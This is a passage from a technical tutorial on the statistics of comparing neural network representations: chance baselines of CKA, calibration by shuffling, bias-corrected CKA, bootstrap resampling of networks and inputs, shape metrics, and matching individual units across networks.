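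The numerator of CKA adds up the products KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ. The n diagonal products contribute about nd². The off-diagonal products average zero because K and L are independent. In the denominator, ‖K‖² is about nd² from the diagonal plus n²d from the roughly n² other entries, and ‖L‖² is about the same. Therefore

CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (n + d)

With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated layers of 1,024 units score about 0.5, and two of 4,096 units score about 0.8. Reducing the chance score of the narrower layers to 0.05 would take 19,456 inputs. For n inputs and layers of unequal widths p and q, *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that amounts to the geometric mean of p/(n + p) and q/(n + q).

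Layer width is only a rough guide to the chance score, because units in a trained layer are correlated and its activations vary in fewer directions than it has units. *From Plato to Aristotle* shows that the exact average of linear CKA over all reorderings of one network's inputs is √(D_X D_Y)/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs and D_X and D_Y are the effective dimensions of the two layers' activations. If two layers have 4,096 units each but an effective dimension of 25, their chance score on 1,024 inputs is about 0.02, not the 0.8 that their width would suggest.

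Width also inflates the scores of representations that are related. Gröger and colleagues construct pairs of tables that share part of their signal, so that CKA would equal a known value c with unlimited inputs. They prove that with a fixed number of inputs, CKA approaches 1 as the layers get wider, whatever c is. For intermediate widths, a calculation like the one above gives a CKA of about (nc + d)/(n + d). The table shows the approximate scores for 1,024 inputs.

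| Units per layer | CKA, unrelated layers | CKA, true value 0.25 | Mutual kNN (k = 10), unrelated layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.01 |

Two unrelated layers of 4,096 units score higher than two related layers of 1,024 units.

Layer width does not affect the chance score of mutual kNN, the share of nearest neighbours that two networks have in common. If the networks are unrelated, each of an input's k neighbours in one network has a k/(n − 1) chance of being among its k neighbours in the other, where n is the number of inputs. The average overlap is therefore k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for k = 10 and n = 1,024. The researcher can use the same k for every comparison.

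The effect of width on chance scores varies by measure. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, the chance score of Procrustes similarity rose with width, much as CKA's did. The mean CCA correlation peaked when the number of units was close to the number of inputs, then fell, while PWCCA stayed near its maximum beyond that point. SVCCA changed little because it first reduces each layer to a few directions, and RSA stayed near zero because it is a correlation.

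### Searching over layers

Researchers rarely know in advance which layer of one network to compare with which layer of another, so many compute the similarity of every pair of layers and report the highest score. The more pairs they search, the higher the maximum tends to be, even if none of the layers are related. There are 144 pairs to search between two 12-layer networks and 2,304 between two 48-layer networks.

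If the chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 4 would be on average about one standard deviation above the mean, the highest of 144 about 2.6, and the highest of 16,384 about 4. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the increase is smaller in practice. Gröger and colleagues prove that, even without independence, the expected maximum over M pairs of layers exceeds the mean by at most a constant times σ√(log M), where σ reflects how widely the chance scores spread.

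Searching over more layers raises the highest CKA even when the networks are unrelated. In pairs of artificial networks in which every layer was an independent table of random numbers, the highest CKA was clearly greater with 128 layers than with two. Larger models usually have both more layers and wider ones, and both differences make them look more alike.

### Calibration by shuffling

Formulas for the null baseline exist for only a few measures, and they depend on how the researcher prepares the tables. Gröger and colleagues instead estimate what chance would produce from the data. Reordering the rows of one network's table breaks the link between the two networks but leaves everything else about both tables unchanged. The procedure has six steps:

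1. choose a significance level α, usually 0.05, and compute the statistic s that will appear in the report, such as the highest CKA over all pairs of layers;
2. put the rows of the second network's tables in a random order, using the same order for every layer;
3. recompute the complete statistic, including the search for the maximum, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are K shuffled values;
4. sort these values together with s, and take the one in position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up, as the critical value τ;
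5. compute the calibrated score, (s − τ)/(s_max − τ), where s_max is the highest possible score (usually 1), and replace any negative result with 0;
6. compute the p-value, (1 + the number of shuffled values that are at least s)/(K + 1).

Every layer must get the same shuffle because the layers of a network resemble one another. Separate shuffles would remove that resemblance and give the wrong distribution for the maximum. Adding 1 in the last step counts the observed ordering as one of the possible orderings, so the p-value is never zero.

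Suppose network A has 12 layers and network B has 24, which gives 288 pairs of layers. With K = 200 and α = 0.05, the critical value is the 191st smallest of 201 values. The researcher also compares A with C, which has much wider layers, and with D.

| Comparison | Highest CKA | Critical value | Shuffled values at or above it | p-value | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.16 |
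| A and C | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.16 |
| A and D | 0.54 | 0.55 | 40 | 0.20 | 0 |

For A and B, the calibrated score is (0.62 − 0.55)/(1 − 0.55) ≈ 0.16. A and C have a much higher raw score but also a much higher critical value, so their calibrated score is the same. A and D score no higher than many of the shuffled comparisons, so there is no evidence that they are related.

Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum would not be enough. At a significance level of 0.05, about 14 of 288 unrelated pairs would exceed their critical values by chance, and taking the maximum would select the highest of them. In the test with artificial networks, scores calibrated in this way still rose with the number of layers.

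Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 shuffles. In their trials, the critical value settled after about 50 shuffles, and the calibrated scores of unrelated tables settled after 100 to 200. Shuffling adds little computing time for measures based on distances or dot products between inputs, because each shuffle only reorders a table already in memory. On an older graphics card, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers for linear CKA and 52 milliseconds for mutual kNN. CCA and Procrustes take longer because they need a new matrix decomposition for every shuffle.

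### Tests on artificial data

To check for false positives, Gröger and colleagues generated pairs of unrelated tables with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 units. Some had normally distributed entries, and others had entries drawn from distributions with more extreme values. Raw scores rose with the ratio of units to inputs, while calibrated scores stayed at zero. The procedure wrongly reported similarity in at most about 5 percent of cases, as intended.

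This result follows from the design, because if two tables are unrelated, the true row order is no different from a shuffled one, and the observed score is equally likely to have any rank among the shuffled scores. The simulations mainly confirm that the procedure works as predicted.

A more informative test measures power, the ability to detect real similarity. Gröger and colleagues gave both tables a shared signal that varied along 1, 5 or 10 directions, then added noise. The detection rate rose quickly with signal strength, and signals with more directions remained detectable at higher noise levels. Where the noise hid the signal completely, raw scores were still around 0.4 to 0.6, while calibrated scores were close to zero.

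A calibrated score of zero can therefore mean that two representations are unrelated, or that their similarity is too weak to detect with the available inputs. The simulated signals were also probably simpler than any in a trained network, so the detection rates may not apply to real comparisons.

### Bias-corrected CKA

In the derivation above, CKA's chance score comes entirely from the diagonals of the Gram matrices. Each diagonal entry is an input's dot product with itself, which is always positive, so it adds to the score however the rows are ordered. This suggests correcting the score by leaving out the diagonals.

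Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, recommend an existing method that does this. It sets the diagonal of each Gram matrix to zero and centres the other entries:

K̃ᵢⱼ = Kᵢⱼ − (Rᵢ + Rⱼ)/(n − 2) + T/((n − 1)(n − 2))

Here Rᵢ is the sum of row i and T is the sum of all entries, both excluding the diagonal. The corrected CKA is the sum of the products K̃ᵢⱼL̃ᵢⱼ divided by ‖K̃‖ ‖L̃‖. It can be negative, and its average over all reorderings of the inputs is exactly zero.

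The correction changed the conclusion when Murphy and colleagues compared two image classifiers with brain scans of three people viewing 720 photographs. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher when the brain responses were paired with the correct photographs than when they were shuffled. With magnetic recordings of brain activity, it was no higher. Corrected CKA was zero for the shuffled data and slightly positive for the correctly paired scans. It also recovered a known pattern that ordinary CKA had obscured, in which early visual areas best match early layers and later areas best match later layers.

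In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, corrected and calibrated CKA gave nearly the same results for a single pair of layers. Corrected CKA takes less computation because it needs no shuffles, but calibration by shuffling works for any measure and can account for a search over layers.

Searching over layers also inflates corrected CKA, often only slightly, but more when the probe set is small. According to *From Plato to Aristotle*, the variance of corrected CKA over all reorderings of n inputs is 2/(n(n − 3)). With 1,024 inputs, the standard deviation is about 0.0014, so a maximum four standard deviations above zero would be about 0.006. With 50 inputs, a maximum that many standard deviations above zero would be about 0.12.

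Removing the diagonal corrects for having too few inputs, but not for recording only some of the units. This second problem arises mostly in neuroscience, where electrodes reach a tiny fraction of the neurons in a brain area. Chun and colleagues show that corrected CKA then underestimates the similarity of the full populations. If each population has effective dimension γ and the researcher records Q units from each, the expected score is approximately the true value divided by

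1 + (γ − 1)/Q

Two perfectly matching populations with an effective dimension of 300 would score about 0.40 if only 200 units were sampled from each. Chun and colleagues developed an estimator that corrects for missing units as well as missing inputs. They tested it by splitting the electrodes in one area of a monkey's visual cortex into two sets, which should on average match perfectly. Their estimator gave values close to 1 even with few electrodes, whereas older versions of CKA gave values that were far too low. A small bias remains because the score is a ratio of estimates. Averaging the estimates over repeated samples before dividing reduces this bias.

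Researchers can usually record every unit in an artificial network, so they need this second correction only if they analyse a subset. In Gröger and colleagues' simulations with a shared signal, the estimator stayed near its maximum while corrected and calibrated CKA gave much lower scores. This is probably because the estimator estimates the similarity of hypothetical populations with unlimited units, where noise that is independent in each unit would average out.

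Neither shuffling nor removing the diagonal prevents a few extreme inputs from dominating CKA. In the earlier example with ten very large activations among 1,000 inputs, CKA would still be about 0.96 after either correction.

### What a significant result means

Shuffling tests whether two representations are related. Two networks trained on the same data will nearly always pass, because both respond to the content of the inputs. Even when Gröger and colleagues compared image models with text models, all 204 pairs were significant, most of them with the smallest p-value that 500 shuffles allow. The p-value can help rule out chance, but it can't show which of two pairs is more alike.

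Similarity can also come from the inputs, as in the earlier example of two effectively random networks whose first layers had a CKA of 0.99. Gröger and colleagues passed the same random inputs through pairs of untrained, unrelated networks and found calibrated CKA scores of zero. That result probably depends on the inputs varying in many more directions than the layer has units. If two random linear layers with d units receive inputs that vary equally in D directions, their CKA approaches d/(D + d) even with unlimited inputs. For 1,024 units and 25 directions, this is 0.98. Photographs also vary mostly along a small number of directions, so untrained networks given the same photographs would still appear related after correction by shuffling.

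The procedure also assumes that, if the networks were unrelated, every ordering of the inputs would be equally likely. Grouped inputs, such as tokens from the same sentence, violate this assumption because shuffling them individually breaks up the groups. For such data, Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles, which either reorder inputs within each group or move whole groups.

An unrestricted shuffle and a shuffle within each class test for different kinds of agreement. Suppose a probe set contains 100 photographs of each of ten animals, and both networks separate the animals perfectly. Each photograph's ten nearest neighbours then come from the 99 other photographs of the same animal, so two networks that agree on nothing else will share about one of the ten on average, a mutual kNN of about 0.10. An unrestricted shuffle gives a baseline of 0.01, so this score looks highly significant.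 Shuffling within each animal gives a baseline of 0.10, which shows that the networks agree only on which animal is in the picture. The within-class shuffle is often the more useful test for classifiers trained on the same labels.

Calibrated scores still have no natural unit. A score of 0.16 means that the raw score is 16 percent of the way from the critical value to the maximum, but it doesn't measure how much of the representation two networks share. The score also depends on α, and it becomes unstable when the critical value is close to 1. With a critical value of 0.98, a difference of 0.01 in raw CKA changes the calibrated score by 0.5. Scores from different measures still can't be compared after calibration.

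A more specific objection concerns the maximum over layers. According to *From Plato to Aristotle*, the critical value for the maximum tends to follow the pair of layers with the highest chance score, while the real similarity may be in a different pair. For example, suppose one pair of layers scores 0.50 with a critical value of 0.20, and another scores 0.62 with a critical value of 0.60. The first pair alone would have a calibrated score of 0.38. But the maximum is 0.62 and its critical value is at least 0.60, so its calibrated score is at most 0.05. The test still controls false positives, but it can hide strong similarity in layers with few effective dimensions.

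Calibrating the highest score across layers can reverse a comparison between models. When *From Plato to Aristotle* compared three sizes of the LLaMA-1 language model with image models, the correlation between model size and the highest CKA changed from 0.68 to −0.85 after calibration, though three sizes are too few to establish a trend in either direction. With layers fixed in advance, calibration preserved the direction of the trend in all four model families. Corrected CKA and mutual kNN are also safer for comparisons across sizes, because each has the same null baseline for every pair of layers.

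### Untrained networks and a same-family ceiling

Comparing untrained networks with the same architectures on the same inputs shows how much of the similarity comes from the architectures and inputs rather than training. If the untrained pair has a CKA of 0.60 and the trained pair has 0.65, training has added little to the score, even if both scores are highly statistically significant.

A ceiling is an estimate of the highest score that could reasonably be expected. For artificial networks, the natural choice is the similarity between networks with the same design and training data but different random seeds. If such pairs score 0.70, a score of 0.65 between two different designs is nearly as high as could be expected. One pair of seeds gives only a rough ceiling, because the score varies between pairs.

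Chun and colleagues used the similarity between two monkeys as a reference of this kind. Their corrected CKA between the animals was about 0.6 for the early visual area V1, 0.45 for the intermediate area V4 and 0.3 for the late area IT. Two image classifiers also matched V1 better than IT, but the similarity between the animals fell by a similar factor. Relative to this reference, the classifiers did about equally well in all three areas, so their lower scores in IT don't necessarily mean that they are poor models of late visual processing.

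The ceiling should be computed on the same probe set as the score under study, because the number of inputs can affect the two differently. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, mutual kNN with a fixed k stayed almost constant between Pythia models with different seeds as the number of images grew from 256 to 16,384. Between different image models, the typical trend implies a drop of more than half over the same range. Comparing a score from a large probe set with a ceiling from a small one would therefore make the image models look less alike than they are.

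## Drawing conclusions about all such networks from a sample

A researcher who trains ten networks and compares every pair usually wants to know how similar two networks from the same training procedure would be on average, including networks that nobody has trained. The average score over the pairs estimates this, but it needs a margin of error. The textbook formula makes that margin much too small because scores that share a network are correlated.

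### Why 45 pairs are not 45 observations

If one of the ten networks is unusual, all nine of its scores will tend to be low.

A simple model separates the effect of individual networks from the effect of particular pairs:

s_ij = μ + a_i + a_j + e_ij

Here s_ij is the similarity between networks i and j, and μ is the average similarity over the whole population, which the researcher wants to know. The term a_i is positive if network i resembles other networks more than average and negative if it resembles them less. The term e_ij is the part of the similarity specific to that pair. The a and e terms average zero and are uncorrelated with one another.

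There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and a_i appears in N − 1 of them, so its weight in the average score is 2/N:

s̄ = μ + (2/N) Σ a_i + ē

The N network terms contribute N × (2/N)² × var(a) to the variance of s̄, which is 4 var(a)/N. The pair terms contribute var(e) divided by the number of pairs. Therefore

var(s̄) = 4 var(a)/N + 2 var(e)/(N(N − 1))

Suppose N is 10 and the standard deviations of a and e are 0.03 and 0.02. The two parts of the variance are 0.00036 and 0.000009, so the standard error is about 0.019. A researcher who wrongly treated the 45 pairs as independent would divide the variance of a single score, 2 × 0.03² + 0.02² = 0.0022, by 45 and get a standard error of 0.007. The 95 percent interval would then be about ±0.014 instead of ±0.038.

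The mistake gets worse as the sample grows. With 25 networks, the correct standard error is 0.012, but the naive one is 0.0027.

In this example, comparing more pairs of the same ten networks adds little precision, and training more networks would help much more. Splitting the ten networks into five separate pairs would give five independent scores, and their average would have a standard error of 0.021. Comparing the other 40 pairs as well reduces it only to 0.019.

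The variance formula holds for any similarity measure on a fixed probe set, as long as the networks are drawn independently from the population. If ten networks were all trained on the data in the same order, they are a sample only of networks trained in that order.

### Resampling whole networks

In practice, nobody knows var(a) or var(e) in advance. The bootstrap estimates the standard error by treating the sample as a stand-in for the population:

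1. compute the table of scores between all N networks once;
2. draw N networks from the sample at random, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all;
3. average the scores over all pairs in the draw, leaving out any pair made of two copies of the same network;
4. repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 1,000 times, and take the standard deviation of the averages as the standard error.

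Drawing pairs instead of networks in step 2 would reproduce the mistaken 0.007.

Leaving out one network at a time gives a similar estimate with only N calculations. Let s̄₍ᵢ₎ be the average score without network i, and let m be the mean of these N averages. The squared standard error is

((N − 1)/N) Σ (s̄₍ᵢ₎ − m)²

Any two of these averages share most of their networks, so they differ much less than averages from two fresh samples would. In the example, their standard deviation is only about 0.007, which the formula converts to the correct 0.019. The individual averages are also useful to check, because if removing one network changes the result a great deal, that network may be a failed run.

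Yang and colleagues used leave-one-out intervals in their study of training objectives. For each objective, they trained ten networks with different starting weights and correlated the two networks' distance tables in each of the 45 pairs.

| Training objective | Mean correlation, layer 1 | Mean correlation, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next token | 0.710 | 0.706 |
| Judging grammar, with correct answers given | 0.762 | 0.775 |
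| Judging grammar, with rewards only | 0.733 | 0.695 |

Networks trained on the same objective from different seeds correlated at about 0.7, whereas in the earlier result a next-token network and a grammar network correlated at only about 0.08. Different seeds therefore can't explain the low correlation between those two networks, although different training inputs might.

Yang and colleagues also compared each network with brain scans of people learning the same artificial language. For each network, they mapped how well its distances between sentences matched those in each part of the brain. In the first layer, the maps of different next-token networks correlated at 0.868 on average (interval 0.793 to 0.943), while those of the grammar networks trained with correct answers correlated at only 0.113 (interval 0.003 to 0.224). The grammar networks were slightly more alike internally than the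 next-token networks, but they matched different parts of the brain from one run to the next. When tested individually, all ten next-token networks significantly matched the scans in at least one part of the brain, but only four of the ten grammar networks did. A laboratory that had trained only one grammar network could easily have reported either a significant match or none.

Correlating each next-token map with the average of the other nine gave 0.925. Averaging nine maps cancels much of what is peculiar to each, which alone would raise the pairwise correlation of 0.868 to about 0.92, so the higher figure isn't evidence of closer agreement.

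### Comparing two training conditions

To test whether two training conditions produce different representations, a researcher can compare similarity within the conditions with similarity between them. Suppose there are five networks in each condition. There are then 20 pairs within conditions and 25 pairs between them. The test has four steps:

1. subtract the average score between conditions from the average score within them;
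2. reassign the condition labels to whole networks at random, keeping five in each group;
3. recompute the difference from the same table of scores, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are K shuffled values;
4. compute the p-value as for shuffled inputs, counting the shuffled differences that are at least as large as the real one.

Each network keeps all its scores when its label changes, so the shuffled data have the same dependence between pairs as the real data. (Shuffling the inputs, described in the previous section, tests whether two networks are related at all.)

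The number of networks limits how small the p-value can be. There are 126 ways to divide ten networks into two groups of five, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.008. It is 0.029 for two groups of four and 0.1 for two groups of three, so an experiment with three networks per condition can't reach the usual 0.05 threshold with this test, however large the difference.

If each seed appears once in each condition, the researcher should swap condition labels only between the two networks that share a seed. Yang and colleagues did this for their brain maps. Ten matched seeds allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 arrangements, so their p-value of 0.001 is about the smallest this test can give.

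Their test compared similarity among next-token networks with similarity between next-token and grammar networks. This difference would be large even if the grammar networks had the same underlying map with more noise, because noisy maps correlate weakly with everything. But the correlation between the two kinds of network would then be roughly the square root of 0.868 × 0.113, or 0.31. The correlation calculated from their figures is about −0.11, so the objectives probably lead to different maps. Averaging the within-condition similarity over both groups, as in step 1 above, makes the test less sensitive to a difference in noise.

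### Inputs are a sample too

Resampling networks shows how much the score would change with new networks and the same probe set. But a researcher who compares networks on 1,000 photographs usually wants to conclude something about photographs in general. The probe set is then also a sample, and the choice of inputs adds more uncertainty.

Inputs raise the same problem of dependence as networks. In a table of distances between n inputs, each input affects n − 1 distances, so the researcher must resample whole inputs, not individual distances.

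*Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) presents a neuroscience method for testing which of several models best predicts the distances between people's brain responses to different images. The method is meant to support conclusions that also hold for new people and new images. The problem parallels that of comparing networks, because the people in the experiments correspond to the networks in a population.

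Resampling people and images at the same time overestimates the uncertainty. The true variance of the result is P + I + E, where P comes from the choice of people, I from the choice of images, and E from measurement noise and from responses that are specific to one person and one image. Resampling only the people gives a variance of about P + E, because E also differs between people. Resampling only the images gives about I + E. Resampling both includes E three times, through the people, the images and their combination, which gives P + I + 3E.

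Their correction combines all three estimates:

V = 2(V_people + V_images) − V_both

Substituting the expressions above gives 2(P + I + 2E) − (P + I + 3E) = P + I + E. For example, if P is 4, I is 9 and E is 2, the three bootstraps give 6, 11 and 19. The correction gives 2 × (6 + 11) − 19 = 15, which is the true total.

The three estimates are uncertain, so V could be implausibly small or even negative. Schütt and colleagues therefore never let V fall below V_people or V_images, or rise above V_both. When a draw contains the same image twice, they also leave out the distance between the two copies.

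Some models have adjustable parameters, such as a weight for each feature. Schütt and colleagues fit these parameters to one set of people and images, then test the model on other people viewing other images, and they repeat both steps in every bootstrap draw. Randomly dividing the data into fitting and test sets adds variance, which they estimate from two or more divisions per draw and subtract. A comparison of networks needs the same precaution if the measure fits a map from one network to another.

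### How Schütt and colleagues tested the method

*Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries*, a 2021 preprint by Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, describes simulations in which the right answer was known. Schütt and colleagues took one layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, as the true model and generated artificial brain scans from its activations. Each simulated person had measurement points at different places in the layer and different feature weights, and each experiment used new photographs. They generated 100 datasets for each setting and compared the spread of results across datasets with the spread that the bootstrap estimated from a single dataset.

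The estimates were fairly accurate with at least 20 people and 40 images. With fewer images, resampling images overestimated the uncertainty. With few people, resampling people underestimated the variance, but multiplying the estimate by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of people, corrects this. With the corrected two-way bootstrap, a wrong layer significantly outperformed the true one in only 0.3 percent of simulations.

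In other simulations, two models made different predictions but were equally accurate. The tests wrongly indicated that one was more accurate in over 5 percent of cases only when they used a bootstrap with fewer than 20 people. Schütt and colleagues also drew small samples from large sets of human brain scans and recordings from mice, and confirmed that conclusions from the samples held for the full sets.

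PolyPythias has ten runs of each size, fewer than the minimum of 20, so the correction for small samples is worth making there. MultiBERTs has 25, which meets the minimum. The formula for V assumes a separate score for each person, so it suits comparing each network with a fixed reference, such as a brain recording. Scores between pairs of networks each depend on two members of the sample, so for these the variance from resampling networks and inputs together is the more cautious choice.

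### When inputs matter more, and when seeds do

*Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026) shows how misleading it can be to consider only the seeds. It compares small image classifiers with brain scans of three people who viewed 720 images. Some of the networks learned by backpropagation, the standard way of computing weight changes, and others had no training, with five seeds of each kind.

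In the late visual area IT, the backpropagation networks had an average RSA score of 0.009, compared with 0.004 for the untrained networks. The lowest backpropagation seed scored 0.0087 and the highest untrained seed 0.0073, so the two groups did not overlap. A permutation test on these ten networks would give a p-value of about 0.008. But when Leutenegger resampled the images, the interval for the difference ran from −0.004 to 0.014, which includes zero.

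The interval implies a standard error of about 0.005 from the choice of images, while the reported spread between seeds implies one of at most about 0.001. Both analyses are correct, but only the first accounts for the choice of images. Backpropagation networks matched IT slightly better on these 720 images, but the data do not show that they would do so on others. The intervals also treat the three people as fixed, so they do not measure variation between people.

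Neither kind of resampling accounts for the researcher's choices of analysis. In the early visual area V1, Leutenegger originally found that untrained networks scored higher, and the result seemed likely to hold for both new seeds and new images. In a later reanalysis, the difference was 0.030 in favour of the untrained networks, with an interval from 0.018 to 0.042. Dividing each unit's activations by their standard deviation changed the difference to 0.011 in favour of the trained networks, with an interval from 0.005 to 0.017. Leutenegger has since added a note to the paper that its main result is not robust.

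Seeds mattered more in *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* by Notaro, Rossato and Puthusserypady (2026). They trained networks to recognize imagined movements from electrical recordings of the brain. An extra term in the training objective rewarded the networks for representing different people's recordings alike. The 12 runs combined four strengths of this term with three seeds. The seed explained 57 to 69 percent of the variance in their measures of the representations, while the strength of the extra term explained 13 to 29 percent.

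For example, one measure was how well each person's table of distances correlated with the average table of the others. Without the extra term, this correlation ranged from 0.252 to 0.456 across the three seeds. Raising the term to its greatest strength lowered the average correlation by only 0.074. A study with one network per setting could therefore have found a large effect in either direction. The percentages are rough because they come from three seeds, and they compare the effect of the seed with that of a training setting, not that of the choice of inputs.

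In a pilot study, researchers can resample networks and inputs separately and compare the two variances to see which contributes more uncertainty to a particular comparison. In simulations by Schütt and colleagues, enlarging the sample of whichever factor varied more generally helped most. Adding inputs usually takes much less computation than adding networks, because it only requires running existing networks on more data.

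### Networks as points in a space

An average score can't show whether the networks in a population form distinct groups or vary along a continuum. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* proposes treating each network's representation as a point in a space where distance measures how dissimilar two representations are.

To draw conclusions about all such networks from a sample, the dissimilarity must satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose the CKA is 0.87 between networks A and B, 0.87 between B and C, and 0.50 between A and C. If the distance is one minus CKA, A and C are 0.50 apart, but the route through B is only 0.26 long. If the distance is instead the angle whose cosine is CKA, the three distances are about 30, 30 and 60 degrees, which satisfy the inequality. A clustering method that assumes true distances could go wrong with the first set of numbers, because two networks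 could both be close to a third without being close to each other.

*Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) describes how to construct shape metrics. The method first centres each table and converts it to a common number of dimensions, such as 100, so that layers of different widths can be compared. It then equalizes the variance in different directions to a degree set by α. Finally, it rotates one table to fit the other and measures either the angle or the straight-line distance between them. With α = 1, the variances stay as they are, which gives the earlier angle of 27 degrees between the example layers A and C. With α = 0, all directions have equal variance, as in CCA, and the angle falls to 0.

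A space of this kind makes three sorts of analysis possible:

- **Clustering:** a researcher can group networks by distance and check whether the groups correspond to training conditions.
- **Averaging:** the average representation is the point with the smallest total squared distance to all the networks. With Procrustes distance, the researcher rotates every table to fit a provisional average, averages the rotated tables, and repeats until the result settles.
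- **Regression:** the researcher gives each network coordinates that reproduce the distances as closely as possible, then tests whether the coordinates predict a property such as accuracy.

The distance from each network to the average shows which networks are typical and which are unusual. It is better to leave the network being measured out of the average, since it would otherwise pull the average towards itself.

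Regression is easiest if ordinary coordinates can reproduce the distances between networks exactly. *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs* (Lin, Herbst and Jegelka, 2026) proves that this is possible for a distance based on linear CKA, proportional to √(1 − CKA), and for GULP, which compares the predictions of regularized linear readouts. But N networks can need up to N − 1 coordinates, and a regression with that many can fit any property of those networks perfectly. The researcher should therefore use only a few coordinates and test the regression on networks not used to fit it.

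A true distance doesn't make the pairs independent. Tests on clusters, averages and regressions must still resample or shuffle whole networks.

### The cost of many pairs

The number of layer comparisons grows with the square of the number of networks and the square of the number of layers per network. A hundred networks with 12 layers each give 4,950 pairs of networks and 712,800 pairs of layers. Gröger and colleagues measured 20 milliseconds per pair for 200 shuffles with linear CKA. At that speed, calibrating all the layer pairs would take about four hours.

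Resampling networks adds almost no computing time, because each draw reuses scores the researcher has already computed. Resampling inputs takes much longer because every score must be recomputed. A thousand draws would take about five times as long as the 200 shuffles. Comparing only corresponding layers, or comparing each network with an average, reduces the work considerably.

Lin and colleagues propose predicting similarity scores from the networks' weights, without running the networks on any inputs. Their method, PARIS, represents a layer as a graph of all the computations that lead to it. The graph includes the trained weights, and reordering a layer's units only relabels its nodes. They train another neural network to predict two layers' similarity score from their graphs, using pairs whose scores are already known. One version, PARIS-Ind, converts each layer into a list of numbers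 once and reuses that list in every comparison. The other, PARIS-Joint, processes the two graphs together, which takes more computation for each pair.

Tests of PARIS used two types of image classifier and two collections of small photographs, with networks that it had not seen in training. Accuracy was the rank correlation between predicted and directly measured scores, averaged over five similarity measures. Among the methods that process each layer separately, PARIS-Ind was the most accurate in three of the four settings, and PARIS-Joint was more accurate still.

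The predictions also helped choose which parts of networks to stitch together. PARIS selected five of 20 possible connections for a full test. Of all the selection methods, PARIS-Ind lost the least accuracy on one photo dataset and PARIS-Joint on the other, although neither was trained on stitching results.

Lin and colleagues report that their method, PARIS, can compare each pair of networks about 37 times faster and with about 11 times less peak memory. These figures exclude the time and memory needed to train PARIS and convert each network to a graph, so the researchers recommend it for repeated comparisons rather than single ones. PARIS also needs a population of similar networks with measured scores to train on.

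Predicted scores are more useful for choosing which pairs to measure than for estimating a population average. PARIS learns from scores on one fixed set of inputs, so a researcher who has only its predictions can't resample the inputs or shuffle them to find the chance level. Its errors may also be similar for all pairs that include the same network, so averaging over many pairs might not remove them. A researcher could use PARIS to search a large collection, then measure a random sample of networks directly to estimate the average and its margin of error.

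## Matching single neurons and learned features

Two layers can hold the same information even if none of their units match. Layers A and B in the earlier example are rotated copies of each other. They score 1 on every whole-layer measure, but no unit of A responds in nearly the same way as any unit of B.

Training could still favour particular units. A nonlinearity such as ReLU acts on each unit separately, so a hidden layer can't be rotated as freely as its units can be reordered. Researchers therefore call the units a privileged basis, meaning a set of directions that the architecture singles out. How often separately trained networks learn the same units must be measured, and the result depends partly on how strictly a researcher defines a match.

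### Three ways to match units

Most methods start from a table of correlations between every unit of one network and every unit of the other, computed over the same inputs. Correlation ignores differences in the units' averages and scales. Here is a small invented table for two layers of three units:

| | Unit 2a | Unit 2b | Unit 2c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1a | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Unit 1b | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
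| Unit 1c | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The simplest method matches each unit of network 1 to the unit of network 2 it correlates with most, which is the highest entry in its row. Units 1a and 1b both match 2a, and 1c matches 2c. The average correlation is 0.73.

One-to-one assignment allows each unit only one partner and maximizes the total across pairs. The best pairing here is 1a with 2b, 1b with 2a, and 1c with 2c, for an average of 0.65. It splits the strongest pair in the table, 1a and 2a, because switching from 2a to 2b would lower 1b's score more than 1a's. With three units there are only six pairings to check. For large layers, the Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying them all.

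The two methods match 1a differently because two units in network 1 have roughly the same role as one unit in network 2. Li and colleagues describe the same problem with a network that uses six units for faces and another that uses five. One-to-one assignment gives the sixth unit an almost unrelated partner, although the second network represents faces just as well. Best partners are therefore better for checking whether a particular unit has a counterpart, and one-to-one assignment is better for checking whether two layers contain the same set of units. Best partners also depend on the direction of the comparison. Starting from network 2, the best partner of both 2a and 2b is 1a, and the average is 0.67.

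Neither method can detect that several units together do the work of one. Sparse prediction can. It predicts a unit y of one network from a weighted sum of the units X of the other, choosing the weights w that minimize

‖y − Xw‖² + λ Σ |wⱼ|

The second term penalizes the weights, and a larger λ sets more of them to exactly zero. If only one or a few weights remain, the unit's counterpart is that single unit or small group of units. Each unit of layer B is 0.71 times one unit of A plus or minus 0.71 times the other, so those two units predict it perfectly.

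A unit's correlation with its best partner is the maximum over many candidates, so it is above zero even for unrelated networks. For p candidates and n independent inputs, the highest correlation expected by chance is roughly √(2 ln p / n). With 4,096 candidates, that is 0.41 for 100 inputs and 0.04 for 10,000. Units that rarely activate need more inputs, because two units that each respond to a single input correlate perfectly if that input is the same.

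### Shared and unshared units in image classifiers

These three methods come from the 2015 study by Li and colleagues, who applied them to four image classifiers modelled on AlexNet. They computed the correlations over the ImageNet validation photographs and all positions in each image. In the first convolutional layer, some units correlated nearly perfectly with a unit in another network, while the worst-matched units had a correlation of only about 0.3 with their closest match. The proportion of units without a good match rose sharply in later layers.

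| Convolutional layer | Units with no partner above 0.5 (percent) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17 |
| 2 | 37 |
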